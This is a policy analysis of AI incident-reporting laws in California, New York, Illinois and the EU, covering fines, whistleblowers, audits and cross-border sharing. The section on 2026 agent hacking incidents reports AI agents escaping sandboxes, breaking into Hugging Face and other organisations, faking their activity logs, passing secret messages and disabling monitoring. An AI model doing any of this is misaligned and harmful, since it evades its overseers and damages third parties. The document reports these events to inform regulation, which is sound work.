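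SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no fine for breaking it. Because the law uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a fast-growing company may pass $500 million months before it can be fined.

The attorney general could still act against such a company under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices in general. The law carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can order a company to stop. Penalties that small would do little to deter a company that didn't want to report.

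### New York and Illinois

In New York, the Department of Financial Services receives reports and writes rules, and the attorney general brings enforcement suits. *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (Schwartz, 2026) describes these suits as actions against large frontier developers, so New York seems to share California's gap in enforcement against smaller ones. People harmed by a model can't sue under the act.

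Schwartz notes that the new office in DFS is meant to evaluate large developers. How closely it does so will depend on its rules and staff. DFS already supervises banks and insurers and is used to examining companies' records, which gives it an advantage in this work over Cal OES, an agency that mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. Developers pay for the new office, so it doesn't have to compete with other state programmes for all of its money.

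New York's attorney general can subpoena documents and witnesses when investigating a business for repeated or persistent illegality. This power would be easier to use against a company that had hidden several incidents than against one that had hidden a single accident.

Illinois requires audits and bars its cities from regulating frontier models. California similarly limits local rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's law doesn't address local regulation. New York City could therefore try to pass its own reporting rules, although a court might find that the state law preempts them.

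### What a fine would cost

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine is:

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

One violation in California would cost it at most $1 million:

$1 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.00005, or 0.005% of revenue

The company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU fine would equal about 11 days of its revenue. New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, or 0.015% of the company's annual revenue, and South Korea's maximum fine is about $20,000.

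| Developer's annual revenue | EU maximum | California maximum for one violation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | €15 million | No penalty under SB 53 |
| $1 billion | $30 million | $1 million, or 0.1% of revenue |
| $20 billion | $600 million | $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue |

The EU's fines are harshest on small companies relative to their revenue. The €15 million figure exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with turnover below €500 million, so a developer with $100 million in revenue could in principle be fined more than a tenth of that. The Act requires fines to be proportionate, which should prevent such a large fine for one late report.

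A Californian developer that hid a single incident could commit three violations: failing to report it, breaking its own framework if that framework promised prompt reporting, and making a false statement if it had publicly claimed always to follow the framework. The penalties would still total at most $3 million. The state would have to prove 600 violations, each receiving the maximum penalty, to match the EU's figure.

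A company deciding whether to report might also consider how likely it is to be caught if it doesn't. Suppose the company with $20 billion in revenue thinks there is a one in ten chance that officials will ever learn about an incident, and expects to lose a $50 million contract if it reports. The expected fine for not reporting is at most $100,000 in California and up to $60 million in the EU. If the company weighed only the expected fine against the lost contract, it would report to the EU's AI Office but not to California.

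This exaggerates the difference, because the Commission is very unlikely to impose the maximum for one unreported accident. But even 1% of the maximum would be $6 million, six times what California could seek. The comparison also leaves out the other consequences of getting caught. An attorney general's lawsuit is public, and it could expose internal emails that injured people then use in their own suits. That may matter much more than the fine to a company about to sell shares or bid for government work.

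### How an authority might learn of an unreported incident

Larger fines won't help much if nobody finds out about the incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives two examples from 2026 involving OpenAI. The company didn't report a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and it hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute suspects that uncertainty about what the Act covers partly explains this. It wants officials to interpret the duty in light of its purpose and give companies more reason to report voluntarily.

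#### Employees

An employee is often the only person outside management who knows about an incident. Brookings sees whistleblower protection as a way to get early warnings from the people closest to the technology. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who discloses that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues successfully can recover attorney's fees. The employee's report is exempt from the state's public records law.

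Winshell (2025) objects in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened the safeguards. The final law covers employees whose job is assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but an engineer who builds warehouse software and happens to see incident logs probably does not, and neither does a contractor.

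The narrowing may do less damage for unreported incidents than Winshell's title suggests. According to the California Legislature's summary, an older law already protects employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a violation of law, and failing to report a critical safety incident is a violation. The warehouse engineer could therefore rely on the older law. She would have much less protection if she disclosed something dangerous that the company had no duty to report, such as a theft of model weights that hadn't injured anyone. Officials are least likely to hear about these events from the company.

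The summary also lists who may receive a protected disclosure under SB 53: the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. Cal OES is not on the list. A safety researcher who used the public reporting portal might have to rely on the older law for protection, and would do better to write to the attorney general.

Large developers in Illinois must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update an employee who makes a report on the investigation every month, and summarise disclosures for directors and officers every quarter. Employees can also call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois provisions as going beyond California's. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions,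 as the firm notes, but the state's general labour law protects workers who report illegal or dangerous conduct. Tam notes that Connecticut has passed a narrower law that concentrates on whistleblowers and internal risk reporting.

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and it covers contractors as well as employees. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports through its online tool. But most of the engineers who would know about an incident work in the United States, and they might find it hard to enforce an EU directive against an American employer.

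#### Customers and the public

In the Antwerp case, the warehouse manager knew about the accident before the developer did. He could report it to Cal OES through its portal, but the office might not review his report. In the EU, a company that builds its own product on someone else's model can formally complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the rules.

Outsiders are most useful for reporting accidents they witness. They can't report that a model deceived its developer during internal testing, because they would never see it happen.

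#### Auditors

An auditor could find an unreported incident by comparing a company's internal incident log with the reports it sent to the state. If the log recorded a model switching off its own monitoring and the company had filed nothing, the auditor could ask why. Tam describes the Illinois audits as checks on compliance, so this question should fall within their scope. An annual audit would still miss an incident that the company never wrote down, and might not catch a January incident until the following year.

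California nearly adopted the same requirement. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 that would have required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The legislature removed the audits before passing the bill. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, predicted that the audits could return under California's next governor.

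California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026. According to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale (Mondaq, 2026), SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write rules for independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check whether AI models comply with laws and standards. The rules will cover these organisations' qualifications and independence. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from conducting covered audits in the state. From 2029, auditors must meet requirements on independence and transparency and keep their records for at least 10 years.

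Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor, so for now Californian developers can decline to buy the service the laws regulate. The laws could matter sooner for the audits that Illinois requires from 2028. Many of these will probably take place in Californian offices, so from 2029 the auditors may need to be on California's register.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check companies' finances. The group contributed to the Illinois bill's language and testified on the California bills. It argues that auditors have a strong reason to be honest because a single fraud can destroy them, as happened to Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's accounts. But the example also supports the opposite view, because Enron was paying Andersen, and investors learned the truth only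 when Enron was collapsing.

AI auditors also lack the detailed common standards that accountants have. The coalition identifies only one generally recognised framework for AI risk, a voluntary one that NIST published in 2023. Virginia, the third state in the coalition's title, has so far only ordered a study of how to license auditors.

### The dispute over "trust but verify"

The idea of "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, 2025), and Ziosi argues for it more fully in the Carnegie paper of November 2026. The state trusts companies to design and disclose their own safety practices because the companies have much of the technical expertise, and public bodies verify the results. This keeps companies from having the final say on whether their safeguards worked, without requiring regulators to guess which safeguards will work on future models.

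*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, accepts the first half of this, calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Support from both institutions suggests that disclosure is the least controversial part of the state laws.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group also quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". The criticism about verification still seems right, because California can verify a claim once it has a reason to doubt it, but SB 53 doesn't provide for routine checks.

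Ziosi largely concedes this. The paper recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and it doesn't treat SB 53 as final. It also argues that early choices, such as how Cal OES sorts the reports it receives, will shape the system for years. One of the paper's writers now works at Cal OES, another works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers is at OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in those choices. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it suggests that few people have this expertise and that they move easily between the companies and the bodies meant to check them.

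In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposed a federal system with much stronger verification. The government would examine developers itself and accredit private verifiers, and it could order an extra examination when it had cause. In the final phase, it would assign one verifier to each area of risk. This would deal with the Andersen problem better than letting companies choose their verifiers, because a verifier that found something embarrassing wouldn't risk losing the client to a more lenient rival. It would be hard to find enough qualified examiners, given the salaries AI companies pay.

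Other critics think the laws already require too much of developers, or place the duties on the wrong people. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, put the RAISE Act on its "AI Terrible Ten" list of bad AI policies. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of state rules costly and confusing and wants a single federal law to override it. A federal law wouldn't necessarily give anyone stronger powers to investigate. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the frontier provisions in a draft federal bill closely followed the three state laws.

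In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, also from the American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing them in frontier models, and that developers can't be expected to do it alone. This is a good point, particularly about incidents. The warehouse operator in Antwerp saw the accident first and had the injured worker on its premises, yet the three states' laws would require only the developer to report it. Requiring large business customers to tell the developer about serious accidents would help, and would make it harder for the developer to claim it didn't know. Checks on developers would still be needed, because customers never see what happens during training or internal use.

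Internal use of AI may soon be the harder problem for enforcers. Ziosi wants California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to report on this automation every quarter and whenever it changes materially. California's internal-use summaries would cover it only if the developer had assessed it as a catastrophic risk. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to inspect the developer if a summary leaves out something important.

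## What the agent hacking incidents of 2026 showed

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems. California's incident reporting law had been in force since January, but state officials said OpenAI didn't have to report the best-known attack, on Hugging Face. The state later learned far more about OpenAI's agents through an investigation by its attorney general, who sued under older consumer protection and nuisance laws.

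### How the incidents came to light

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed these breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The table covers the main cases.

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Authority heard | Public heard | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
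| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | EU authorities, on an unclear date | 16 July (the breach); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Probably in the EU; not in California, according to officials |
| OpenAI agents get into an Australian Medicare portal | June | Unclear | Australian government, September | By 16 November at the latest | Unclear in the EU; apparently not in California |
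| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | Unclear | Unclear | 4 September | Unclear in the EU; not in California |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | Unclear in the EU; not in California |
| Meta's systems breach outside organisations | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Between late July and 9 September | Unclear in the EU; not in California |
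| Google | No comparable incident disclosed by late July | – | – | – | – |

California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The Australian government reportedly heard about the portal incident only in September. The San Francisco news site Mission Local notes that the public learned about the German website incident from Reuters, not from OpenAI, and that SB 53 didn't cover that incident or the ones at Anthropic and Meta.

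Anthropic announced in July that its Claude models had left their testing environments and got into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, three to four months before the public learned of the incidents.

In late July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* listed Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers that had disclosed nothing similar. Meta had disclosed something similar by 9 September. Mission Local's September account and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) don't mention a breach by Google's models. This is only weak evidence that Google had none, because a company in its position had no general duty to tell the public.

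Some disclosed events had no known victim. On 20 July OpenAI announced that it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In April, a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. It did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked it to do. A near-miss rule might cover events like these.

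### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The test was supposed to take place in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the open internet, but the agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

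About 1,200 agents found a message board that some of them had set up inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 joined the attack, which lasted around two and a half days. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and at least one unreleased OpenAI model that was more capable.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, then announced the breach on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, though Mission Local reports that it had noticed irregular activity as early as May. After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, NPR reports.

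OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. They could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report, published on 26 August, is therefore much more informative about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June.

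OpenAI also notified EU authorities, probably because the Code of Practice, which it has signed, requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches. The argument that the AI Act doesn't apply to unreleased models is weaker here because GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market. But GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation after an incident, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Anthropic's engineers, who had a similar problem, might have learned nothing from OpenAI's notification.

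### California's reading of SB 53

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He seems to have been right for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53.

The weights clause doesn't apply, because no public account suggests that anyone took or altered a model's weights in the attack, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but the loss-of-control clause also requires a death or bodily injury. The catastrophe clause fits slightly better, because the behaviours it lists include carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, as the agents did. But nothing disclosed so far suggests harm close to 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in losses.

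The deception clause is harder to rule out. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. METR's investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs and left each other secret messages. Faking a log that the developer relies on looks like deceiving the developer.

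KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. This probably overstates the exclusion, which covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, whereas OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test with the safety filters off was bound to elicit some concealment, because hackers normally hide their tracks. But this argument is stronger for concealment from a target inside the sandbox than for false records about an escape that OpenAI never wanted.

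Reasonable officials could disagree on the remaining question of whether the agents' behaviour demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents worked together against a real company for days before their developer knew, and models that can do this to Hugging Face might be able to do it to a hospital or a bank. OpenAI could reply that the damage was limited, and that the test shows little about the risk from the products it sells because it had removed the models' usual safeguards. The California Legislature's findings in *California SB 53* (2025) favour reporting, since they call timely reports essential so that authorities learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

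Snow spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. In September a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true but doesn't address the argument about deception. The deception clause is easy to overlook. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) listed only the other three kinds of incident when it summarised the definition shortly after Newsom signed the law.

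A later event may fit the clause better. In early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests wouldn't apply. OpenAI would still have had to judge whether the agents were deceiving it and how much risk this showed. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts reports from the state's public records law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

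Senator Scott Wiener believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an interest in saying so, but an incident definition based on what a model did, rather than on whether it injured someone, would have been much more likely to cover the attack. New York's original RAISE Act had such a definition.

### When reports would have been due

The next table counts from 20 July, when OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible, and assumes for comparison that each rule applied.

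| Rule | Time allowed | Latest date for a first report | Did it apply in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | One to four hours | 20 July | No; they cover networks in China and services provided through them |
| California, as the November report proposes | 48 hours | 22 July | No; it is only a proposal |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | 23 July | No; both laws start in January 2027 |
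| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | Five days | 25 July | Probably |
| EU Code of Practice, serious harm to property | 15 days | 4 August | Only if property includes data |
| California | 15 days | 4 August | No, according to Cal OES |
| EU AI Act, for a company outside the Code | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date | OpenAI has signed the Code |

South Korea has no deadline for reporting individual incidents under its AI Basic Act.

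OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, before any of these deadlines except China's. A shorter deadline in California would therefore not have changed when officials learned that OpenAI was involved. The longer delay came before OpenAI recognised the attack. If it had done so when the attack began on 11 July and faced a 72-hour deadline, its report would have been due on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face's first public statement.

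New York and Illinois could do a little better than California here, because a reasonable belief is enough to start their deadlines. A developer that saw signs of an escape in June couldn't safely wait for a victim to get in touch. Neither their wording nor California's helps much when a company isn't checking its own logs. New York and Illinois also share California's definition, so they would still have required a report only if the escape met one of its four clauses.

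### What California learned from its attorney general

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI for information. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates the subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK dates one to October. Both may be right, since the state refers to "subpoenas" in the plural. Bonta was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that demanded information from OpenAI, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

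OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Bonta called the Hugging Face incident "only one of 80 known incidents", but OpenAI reported these as losses of control, and nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. OpenAI's definition of losing control and the period the count covers aren't public.

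California sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. It also alleges that agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Reuters describes the case as the first state lawsuit over these cyberattacks.

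Bonta sued under two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. Under the first, the state argues that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models. Under the second, which covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. The complaint's caption cites both laws but not SB 53.

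The state wants court orders changing how OpenAI tests its models, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The complaint names two OpenAI entities. If a court counted every one of 80 incidents as a single violation by each of them, the penalties would be:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

A court might count differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements or people misled, and could reach a much larger total. The orders on testing would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

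OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab". He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying when agents don't follow the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance.

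Pusateri has a point, because Anthropic and Meta have admitted similar breaches and California hasn't sued them for it. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's record is worse than its rivals', because nobody has published comparable figures for the other companies. If every developer had to report each loss of control under the same definition, the state could answer Pusateri's objection by comparing the companies' figures.

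An investigation is also a poor substitute for routine reporting. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to say as little as possible. Bonta began asking only after Hugging Face and OpenAI had made the attack public, and he might never have asked if the agents had attacked a company that didn't notice.

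The figure of 80 helps answer the complaint that a broader law would overwhelm officials with reports. If OpenAI's 80 losses of control all happened within one year, it would have filed about three reports every two weeks. Five developers with similar records would file about 400 a year, or eight a week. A small office could read that many, though it couldn't investigate them all in depth.

### Proposals to change the reporting rules

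OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, asked California in a LinkedIn post to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections to stop models from getting around a developer's internal security.

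Mandatory monitoring would address the delay before an incident is discovered, which no reporting deadline can fix. The word "could" would also cover some failed attempts. But the passage about monitoring doesn't explicitly call for more incident reports, and its definition of a serious incident is narrow. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not agents disabling OpenAI's own monitoring, because that wouldn't involve a third party's information. A company facing an investigation also has an interest in helping to write the rule. Legislators needn't reject the idea for that reason, but they would be wise to define serious incidents more broadly than OpenAI suggested.

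GovAI published a fuller set of seven recommendations on 18 September. The table applies each one to the year's events.

| Recommendation | What it might have changed in 2026 | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Officials could have heard about escapes that had no victim | More reports of minor events |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | There would have been less doubt about attacks that began in tests | Developers might test less aggressively |
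| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Investigators could have looked at what OpenAI knew in May | Few people are qualified, and developers would have to open up confidential systems |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI sooner | An agent that escapes might also evade the tracing |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Investigators could have checked the faked logs against other records | Storage costs and the risk of leaks |
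| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI would have had less to fear from disclosing all 80 incidents | A careless company might escape liability |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Developers could have learned from one another's escapes | Shared details might help attackers or rivals |

The suit against OpenAI makes the sixth recommendation more important. According to NPR, California built its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. OpenAI had promised on 16 September to err on the side of transparency about misbehaving agents, and other companies may now conclude that such openness is risky. But a broad safe harbour could have protected OpenAI from a claim that it ignored warnings for weeks, and the state should be able to punish that sort of conduct. A better rule would bar officials from using the report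 itself as evidence but let them prove negligence from other records.

Such reports have uses beyond enforcement. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a research paper that counts near misses as incidents, notes that incident information can reveal new risks, show whether safeguards work and help insurers set prices. Companies could use information about their own incidents for all of this, but they would learn much more if they also had information about other companies' incidents.

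California's proposals came from an executive order that Newsom signed on 18 September. He asked state agencies how to expand mandatory reports to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Government Operations Agency responded with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report it wrote in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts. The report is dated 16 November, the day of the lawsuit, and Newsom released it two days later.

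The agency recommends expanding incident reporting and cutting the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Expanding the definition would matter much more, because under the present one Cal OES would still have said that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack on Hugging Face, even with a 48-hour deadline.

Several other recommendations would help officials find out about incidents that a company doesn't report. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and licensed auditors would assess models throughout development and give regulators their unredacted findings. Developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. This is the closest California has come to a training-run notification, though officials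 would learn about a company's research methods rather than the size of a particular model.

The state could also order a developer to shut down a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of loss of human control. Cal OES would have to investigate after every such order. If that were the only trigger, Cal OES would not have investigated the Hugging Face attack, because the attack had ended a week before OpenAI discovered it and there was probably nothing left to shut down. GovAI's version, which triggers an investigation based on how serious the incident is, would work better.

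Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reproduces material from the governor's office and includes only favourable reactions. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, for example, praised the report as "tightly focused on the most important things". That focus is also a limitation, because the report covers only catastrophic risk and leaves out harms such as discrimination and damage to children's mental health.

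Critics elsewhere raise two main objections. The first is that auditors may be reluctant to upset the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers. To address this, the report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. The second objection is that the federal government should handle this. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he doesn't regret opposing SB 1047 and that federal regulation would be better. He may be right, but Congress hasn't passed a reporting law, and California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard if one is adopted.

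### Bills since the November report

The recommendations aren't binding, and the legislature would have to pass most of them into law. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). This schedule looks very optimistic, because legislators can't propose new bills until they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

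On 1 December Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. He didn't name them, but Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) identifies two state senators with related proposals. Josh Becker proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development, and Jerry McNerney proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Neither description mentions incident reporting. Newsom also planned an executive order for the following week so that agencies could start preparing for laws that haven't passed.

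New rules could take effect immediately if the legislature passed them in a special session. The decision to call one will more likely fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January. Becerra described the report as a starting point and promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting", but he hasn't publicly committed to a definition or to the 48-hour deadline.

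## Whether the reports could be shared internationally

Suppose the Japanese government wants the reports on the Antwerp accident because warehouses in Osaka use the same AI agent. The European Commission could send the confidential details only if it had a confidentiality agreement with Japan. Cal OES has no clear authority to send its report to Japan, though New York's DFS may have that authority. An international body would find it even harder to get the reports, because legislators wrote these rules with government agencies in mind.

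### What the European Commission may pass on

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential, including training-run notices and incident reports. Recital 167, the passage of the preamble that explains this rule, lists what they must protect, including trade secrets, national security and the integrity of legal proceedings.

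Article 78(5) allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the exchange is necessary, complies with any relevant international and trade agreements, and is covered by a confidentiality arrangement between the two sides that guarantees adequate protection. Japan could sign such an arrangement. An international organisation seems less likely to qualify, because the article refers to "regulatory authorities of third countries" and an organisation's secretariat isn't obviously one. The Commission could still give the organisation information that isn't confidential, or ask the developer for permission to share the rest.

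The Commission has more freedom to issue warnings, because Article 78(4) preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and spread warnings across borders. In the Antwerp case, the Commission could probably tell the authorities in Tokyo that a certain warehouse agent may override an order to stop. Releasing the root cause analysis would be harder to justify, because it might describe how the developer trained the model.

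Article 78 also limits what the Commission can collect. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers under the Act, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The AI Office would therefore need its own reason under the Act to demand the location of a developer's chips, and an international body's interest in the information would not be enough.

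An analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 lets companies use trade secrecy to obstruct regulators. If so, the Commission may itself lack complete information, even before any foreign government asks for a report. This worry seems somewhat overstated for the largest models, because Article 78 governs how officials handle information, and a developer that refuses a formal request for documents still risks a fine.

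### What California and New York may pass on

Under SB 53, Cal OES and the attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The list of recipients doesn't include foreign governments or international bodies. It may not include New York's agencies either, since "state agencies" most naturally means California's own.

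The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so Cal OES can refuse a journalist's request for one. The exemption doesn't by itself forbid officials from sharing the reports, but the legislature would have had little reason to list four recipients if officials could send them to anyone they like.

The safest way for California to share a report with Japan is therefore through the federal government. SB 53 doesn't restrict what the federal government does with a report it receives. However, California's records exemption wouldn't bind a federal agency, so the developer would have to rely on federal exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information.

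New York's rule is looser. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the DFS office send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The office may consider how severe the incident was, whether the risk continues, and whether it needs to coordinate with other agencies "or other entities". The act doesn't define a governmental entity or limit the term to American ones. A developer could argue that the legislature meant only American agencies. New York could reply, fairly convincingly, that it copied most of California's text but chose broader words here.

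| Authority | Possible recipients | What it may send | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Regulators outside the EU | Confidential information, where necessary | A confidentiality arrangement with adequate protection |
| Cal OES | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Incident reports and protected employees' reports | Must strongly consider trade secrets and security |
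| New York's DFS | "Other governmental entities" | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | May consider trade secrets and security |

New York can also share internal-use summaries under the same rule as incident reports, but California's sharing clause doesn't mention them, and Cal OES must limit access to personnel with a specific need to know. The summaries are the states' best source of information on unreleased models, so this omission could keep even the federal government from learning about those models.

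The Commission could also share incident reports with California, but Cal OES would have to count as a regulatory authority and promise to keep the information confidential. The US Constitution bars a state from making an agreement with a foreign power without the consent of Congress. States often avoid this restriction by signing non-binding memoranda with foreign governments, but it is debatable whether a non-binding promise "guarantees" confidentiality.

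### The anonymised annual reports

Foreign governments will be able to learn something from the states' annual reports. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's reports start a year later and must also include any changes to the law that the office recommends. Neither state's reports may include information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

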